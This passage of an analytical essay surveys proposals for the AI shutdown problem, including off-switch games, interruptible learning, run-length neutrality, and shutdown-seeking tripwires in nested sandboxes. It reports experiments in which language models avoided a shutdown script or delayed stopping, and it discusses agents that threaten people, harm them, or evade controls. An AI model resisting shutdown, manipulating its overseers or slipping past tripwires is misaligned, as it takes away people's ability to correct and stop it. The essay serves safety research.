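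If the person can make mistakes, both failures return. A robot that is fairly sure its plan is good goes ahead without asking, and one that is fairly sure its plan is bad switches itself off before the person can wrongly approve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled the person more realistically, as someone who errs mostly when little is at stake. They defended some disobedience, arguing that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off-switch. The robot also has a better reason to switch itself off than an agent that does so to escape a penalty, because the robot expects its plan to do harm.

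Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its reason to wait, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain will ask so often that it is of little use. Carey's more basic objection is that the proof assumes the robot reasons correctly about what the person might want, while people need an off-switch most when the robot has been built wrongly. In Carey's games, an AI with the reversed sign was uncertain about the person's wishes but still ignored the order, because every possibility it considered favoured carrying on. Soares and colleagues made a similar objection in 2015, using the example of an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

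#### Learning that ignores interruptions

An agent's learning rule can also make it indifferent to being stopped. Arbital summarises work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on a button that forces an agent to do nothing for a few rounds. An agent trained with Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid the button, because it values each situation as if it will always be free to take the best action next. Another common algorithm, SARSA, learns from what actually happened, so an agent using it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change to SARSA corrects this.

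By the same reasoning, a Q-learning agent shouldn't learn to seek interruptions that spare it a penalty. But this holds only if the agent resumes after the interruption. If pressing the button ends the episode, Q-learning does learn that the penalties stop there. The analysis also doesn't cover agents that can rewrite their own code or build successors.

#### No preference between long and short runs

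The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the choice between guarding and pressing the button is hard to avoid. As Thorstad explains, Thornley considered an agent that can prevent a press, leave the button alone or press it, where each choice changes only the probability of shutdown. He made six assumptions, most of them standard principles of rational choice. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will reliably press the button if it has the opposite preference.

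Thorstad mainly doubts the assumption that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with its button, and not about whether it has tampered. An agent that respects people's wishes would care if a person had asked it to stop. The request is also evidence that carrying on may be harmful. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The objection weakens the case that capable agents will resist shutdown, but only if the agents have absorbed some respect for what people want.

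Thornley's remedy is to train agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers ten coins to five in a hundred-step run, but has no preference between a hundred-step run and a ten-step one. It has no reason to spend coins on changing the length of its run, because it would end up with fewer coins however long the run lasted.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents for this in gridworlds where a button makes the run longer. Their training reward counts for less when an agent keeps choosing the same length. They measured the result in two ways:

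neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (coins collected in runs of length l ÷ most coins possible at that length)

P(l) is the probability that the run has length l, and the coin counts are averages. With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the agent chooses each length half the time. Thorstad reports that the trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

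An agent can score high on this definition of usefulness and still collect fewer coins. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or two coins if it presses the button and gets five steps. An ordinary agent always lengthens the run and collects two. The neutral agent does so half the time and averages 1.5, though its usefulness is 1, the maximum. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 while the ordinary agent collected 100. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and doubts that it is worth accepting until there is better evidence that agents will resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

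The proposal does well on the two-sided test when interfering with the button leaves the agent worse off. When it doesn't, the agent in these gridworlds interferes half the time by design. The proposal would also weaken one motive that an impact penalty creates, since an agent with no preference between long and short runs can't prefer a short one for its smaller total penalty. But it wouldn't keep a robot from cutting its own motor at the first step of a hundred-step run, because the run is the same length either way. With a heavy enough penalty on empowerment, the robot still prefers the run in which it can't move.

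#### Ranking the goals

Nayebi's 2025 framework gives the agent separate goals in strict order of priority instead of balancing them. Deference to people and preserving their access to the off-switch rank above the task reward, so no task is valuable enough to justify blocking a shutdown. The designer therefore does not have to find the exact reward that would make up for what the agent loses by being shut down.

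*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a similar priority. If a designer adds the value of shutting down to the value of the task, the robot can be both useful and safe to stop only if the value of shutting down depends on what the person has said. The robot should place more value on whichever state, on or off, the person has ordered. Evading a stop should count as infinitely worse than any loss on the task.

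Making the value of shutdown depend on the owner's order helps with both parts of the test, because a robot that has been told to stay on gains nothing by stopping. When nobody has given an order, the result depends on how the designer scores the highest-priority goals. Suppose the highest goal is deference, defined as disobeying as few orders as possible, and a working robot has a one-in-a-million chance of misunderstanding an order. A robot that has switched itself off disobeys no orders, so it scores slightly better on deference, and under strict priority no amount of task reward can make up the difference. To prevent this, the designer has to count unprompted shutdown as a failure of deference.

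Giving an impact penalty strict priority over the task has a similar effect. Taken literally, strict priority means the task reward can decide only between actions with equal penalties. If a no-op incurs no penalty and useful work incurs even a small one, the robot stays idle unless the designer treats penalties below some threshold as zero.

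## Agents designed to want shutdown

Most researchers treat an agent that presses its own stop button as a failure, but a few have proposed designing an agent to want this. The agent would work for people only because it couldn't yet reach the button. If it became capable enough to do so, it would switch itself off before doing anything worse.

Martin and colleagues suggested designing agents to prefer death in 2016, after showing that an agent whose rewards are all negative seeks death. They described such a preference as a *tripwire*, which the online forum LessWrong's *Tripwire* entry defines as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and automatically shuts it down. A designer normally has to specify the condition that sets off a tripwire, and a sufficiently intelligent agent may find a way round it. An agent that prefers death needs no such condition. Martin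 and colleagues expected it to destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further towards superintelligence. They also warned that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that finding a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

### A button locked in a safe

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea into a two-part design. The AI's only final goal is to be shut down, and an "unfriendly environment" prevents this until the AI gains a dangerous capability. Nobody else shares the AI's goal, but people control the easiest way to reach it, so they can ask for work in return for shutting the AI down.

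Suppose the developers are worried that their AI will learn to hack. In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, they give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button and lock the button in a safe, which the AI can open only by breaking cryptographic codes. They also promise to open the safe once it has finished its tasks. The AI then takes whichever way is quicker. Say that shutdown is worth 100 points to it, less 5 per cent for each day of delay, and that its job takes 20 days:

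| Time the AI needs to crack the safe | Value of cracking it | Value of doing the job | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never could | 0 | 36 | The job |
| 60 days | 5 | 36 | The job |
| 2 days | 90 | 36 | Cracks the safe and shuts down |

When the AI becomes good enough at hacking, it stops working, opens the safe and presses the shutdown button. The developers find the safe open and the AI shut down, so they learn that it could break codes before it has used this skill on anything else.

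Whether the alarm goes off depends on how long the job takes as well as on the AI's skill. An AI that could crack the safe in five days would still prefer to finish a two-day job, because finishing the job is worth 90 points to it and cracking the safe is worth 77. The developers would then shut it down as promised and never learn that it could hack.

Goldstein and Robinson described other tripwires. Developers could put the shutdown instructions on a website, to catch an AI that gets online, or put the button outside a robot's locked room. They could also order the AI not to shut down, so that it can stop only if it learns to disobey.

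Eric Zhang's forum post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (2023) independently proposed a similar design. Zhang's AI does care about its task, but it cares more about shutting down, and it can shut down by solving a set problem. If the problem were slightly outside its field, an AI that had begun to think more widely than its designers intended would solve it and shut down. Zhang acknowledged that there might be no suitable problem, because any useful AI could solve an easy one and an AI that could solve a hard one might already be out of control.

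### Whether shutdown is an easy and safe goal

Goldstein and Robinson argued that shutdown is much easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define it as using less than a certain amount of computing power, and reward the AI in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. The same goal would work for any job. They admitted that the AI might come to care about the button itself, and so have a reason to disconnect it in order to press it without shutting down.

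*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes another way training can go wrong. Reward functions often give some credit for progress towards a goal, and an AI that earns credit for steps towards shutdown may stay on to keep earning it. Suppose pressing the shutdown button earns 10 points and standing beside it earns 0.5 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing there forever is worth 5 points, so the AI presses the button, but with a discount factor of 0.996 it is worth 125 points, so the AI never presses it.

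Marklund and colleagues gave only a theoretical argument about shutdown, but they also described an agent that got stuck like this in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because its learned reward gave it credit for being there and finishing the level would have ended the game. An AI can earn the reward for shutdown only once, so even a small repeated credit for getting close may outweigh it, which may make an AI hard to train for this goal.

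Goldstein and Robinson next claimed that a shutdown goal gives an AI less reason to gather power or resist being stopped. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may keep using resources to make more and recount them. An AI that wants to shut down does nothing more once it succeeds, and it can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because an AI that is still thinking knows it is still on.

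This is a good argument about what happens after shutdown, but it doesn't address what the AI might do beforehand to improve its chances. Goldstein and Robinson also conceded that the AI might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it would let people shut it down but not necessarily correct it.

If the AI sets off the tripwire by opening the safe, developers know it can break codes, but if the safe stays shut, the AI may lack the skill or have a different goal from the one they meant to give it. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledged that their design doesn't help with an AI that hides its real goal during testing, or with one whose goal changes later.

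### Threats and misbehaviour

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. In the example with the safe, suppose the AI could make a threat that takes two days and works half the time. The threat would be worth 45 points, compared with 36 for doing the job. Actually harming people might work more often than threatening them.

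Such an AI would be unusually difficult to deter. People may respond to an AI's threats by switching it off, which is a serious risk for an AI with almost any other goal but would fulfill the goal of a shutdown-seeking AI.

Goldstein and Robinson replied that a shutdown goal lets developers fail safely and try again. They imagined an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off. The developers could change the next version so that it gains less by misbehaving, perhaps by shutting it down slowly and keeping its computing power just below what it would need to cause more trouble. If a slow shutdown took 30 days, the two-day threat would be worth at most 19 points, and the AI would do the job.

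This works only if the slow shutdown takes longer than the job. A 60-day job is worth 5 points to the AI, so it would do better to misbehave and wait. A slow shutdown also can't reverse harm the AI has already done.

The developers could instead promise to stop the AI at the first sign of a threat. The AI would then never need to do more than threaten, but it would do no work either. Goldstein and Robinson discussed this dilemma, in which the AI is either unsafe or useless, and argued that critics would have to show that no suitable environment is possible. But the burden of proof should be on the people proposing a safety device. Goldstein and Robinson's reply is convincing for a weak AI in a laboratory, where the worst it can do is upset someone, but not for an AI that could do lasting damage to get itself shut down.

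The better answer is to treat manipulation as another dangerous capability and give an AI that develops it an easy way to shut itself down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes putting one sandbox, a closed computing environment, inside another. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weak enough that an AI with any worrying skill could get out and reach the shutdown button just outside. To catch an AI that can manipulate people, the developers could include puzzles about what other people are thinking, and solving them would release the AI from the inner sandbox. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating a real person, which the developers could misjudge.

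### Making sure that it stays off

An AI that wants to stay off for good has a reason to prevent people from restarting it. Zhang listed extreme ways it might do this, including killing its operators, killing everyone and destroying the universe. Goldstein and Robinson replied that an AI that first tried to overpower people might fail and lose its chance to shut down, so pressing the shutdown button would be more reliable.

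We can test this reply with the earlier figures for an agent that wants to be off in ten years' time. Switching itself off gave the agent a 95 per cent chance of being off then, and the most destructive option gave it a 99.9 per cent chance. If a failed attempt at destruction left the agent running for good, the attempt would be worth making only if its chance of success were above about 95.1 per cent. The reply therefore holds for an agent that people could probably defeat, but not for one they almost certainly couldn't.

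A designer could give the AI a goal that is met once the AI has been off for a moment. It would then have no reason to prevent a restart. But Goldstein and Robinson noted that an AI that expects to be restarted, especially one with a second goal, might set up defences before shutting down to stop people from permanently disabling it while it is off.

Conitzer suggested giving the AI the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. If it wanted only to press the button, it might find a way to do so and stay on. If it wanted only to be off, it might choose another method, such as blowing up the world. The combined goal rules out both outcomes, but the AI could still delay shutting down and make large changes to the world to improve its plan's chance of working.

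The AI might also build successors to check that it had really shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expected the AI to make any successor seek shutdown too, since it would share people's worries about a new AI. This reply is weak. People worry about what a new AI will do because they have to live with the results, but an AI that cares only about its own shutdown will have shut down by then.

### Whether the AI would do any work

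An AI that wants only to shut down might spend all its time looking for a way to do so. Conitzer answered that designers should be able to arrange things so that, after a short try, the AI does best to give up and start its task. Suppose the AI starts with a 50 per cent belief that it can solve a puzzle, and that an AI with that ability succeeds on half its attempts. After five failures, the AI should put the chance that it has the ability at about 3 per cent and the chance that its next attempt will work at about 1.5 per cent, so it would do better to start its task.

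Conitzer also described a danger in the opposite case, where an AI works well for years, people come to depend on it, and it then finds a way to shut itself down. Going back to an older AI might not help if the method came from a new discovery in the outside world, because the older AI could use it too. Conitzer therefore preferred puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

A commenter on Zhang's post doubted that a clever AI would accept the bargain. An AI that would rather not exist might see the offer as a threat, and refuse to work so that developers would gain nothing by creating AIs like it. Zhang answered that an AI capable of this reasoning should already have set off the tripwire. That supports using the tripwire as an alarm, but the AI still wouldn't do the work developers want. The commenter thought the idea might be better as a "fire alarm", in which developers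 test whether each new AI can shut itself down and never ask it for anything else.

Another commenter thought it might be morally terrible to create a mind that wishes not to exist, and Zhang added this to the post's list of problems. A better tripwire would not answer this objection. If such an AI could suffer, a slow shutdown would prolong its suffering.

Goldstein and Robinson also considered using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Developers would test their process on these AIs, then release others with ordinary goals. This avoids the loss of useful work, but they acknowledged that the AI people use would have no tripwire. Thorstad, who lists their proposal among the technical strategies for the shutdown problem, argues that such strategies carry a high safety tax.

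### What developers do after the alarm

Conitzer set out four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI. First, an AI must need less capability to escape the inner sandbox than to be dangerous. Second, the developers must test an AI that can escape but is not yet dangerous before they build a stronger one. Third, that AI must immediately escape and press the button. Fourth, the developers must respond to this alarm and stop building stronger AIs.

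To see how each assumption can fail, suppose that we can score skill at hacking from 0 to 100. An AI can get out of the inner sandbox at 50 and is dangerous at 70:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The developers test AIs at 40 and 55, and stop when the second shuts down | They never build a dangerous AI |
| They go straight from 40 to 75 | They get no warning before they build a dangerous AI |
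| The AI at 55 finishes its job before it presses the button | The warning comes late |
| The AI at 55 shuts down, and they strengthen the sandbox so that only an AI at 80 can escape | An AI at 75 is dangerous and can't reach the button |
| An AI scores only 40 at hacking but is very good at manipulation, for which they made no exit | It is dangerous and can't reach the button |

Conitzer was particularly worried about the fourth case, in which developers might keep strengthening the inner sandbox so that the AI does its job, and competitors might push one another to take larger risks. Goldstein and Robinson saw repeated shutdowns as a chance to learn how to design better environments. But developers who keep changing the AI until it stops shutting down may end up with one that has lost the ability to shut itself down, has lost the goal of doing so, or merely faces a stronger barrier. In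 all three cases, the AI would stay in the sandbox and keep running. The reply about trying again therefore holds only if the developers find out why the AI shut down and deal with that danger before they restart it, which the AI's goal cannot make them do.

### Evidence from language models

The papers by Goldstein and Robinson and by Conitzer are conceptual and include no experiments. Tests of whether language models obey orders to stop are relevant to two of the papers' assumptions.

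One assumption is that an AI will put shutdown first if its designers tell it to. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that a script would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Clear instructions had a large effect, but a tripwire has to work on the first dangerous occasion.

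The other assumption is that the AI will stop immediately. Biyani and colleagues let their models check a signature to see whether an order to stop was genuine, and some confirmed that it was but still carried on. One model, Kimi K3, put off stopping because it had finished a piece of code but not yet submitted it. Conitzer had similarly warned that an AI trained always to complete its objectives might finish its secondary task before shutting down.

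Biyani and colleagues also planted false orders to stop in files that the models read during their work, this time with no signature to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped, but it also did not comply with 47.5 per cent of genuine orders on the same set of tasks. A model that wanted to shut down would have little reason to check whether an order was genuine, so anyone who could plant a message might be able to stop it.

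### The same act as a fault and as a safeguard

A shutdown-seeking AI that opens the safe and a robot that cuts its motor to escape a penalty on empowerment both end their own work. The robot in the earlier example cut its motor at the first step because β was above 3.8, so its owner got no work from it and learned only that the penalty was too high. The AI works until it gains a skill that its developers had decided was dangerous, and they learn from its shutdown that it has the skill.

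An empowerment penalty can give an agent a reason to disable itself when it gains too much ability, but the penalty counts harmless abilities along with dangerous ones. At β = 2, a robot that earns 12 points per step loses points overall once its empowerment exceeds 6 bits, and it could avoid the loss by cutting its motor. Three more vases within reach would take the robot from 4 bits to 7, and it could also get back below the limit by breaking them.

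Conitzer suggested that an impact penalty could make a tripwire safer by discouraging the AI from doing anything before it shuts down except pressing the shutdown button. Attainable utility preservation would be unsuitable here because it penalises an agent for ending its own run, which conflicts with the goal of shutdown. A penalty on changes to the world would work better, provided that it also counted the effects the AI expects to occur after it is off.
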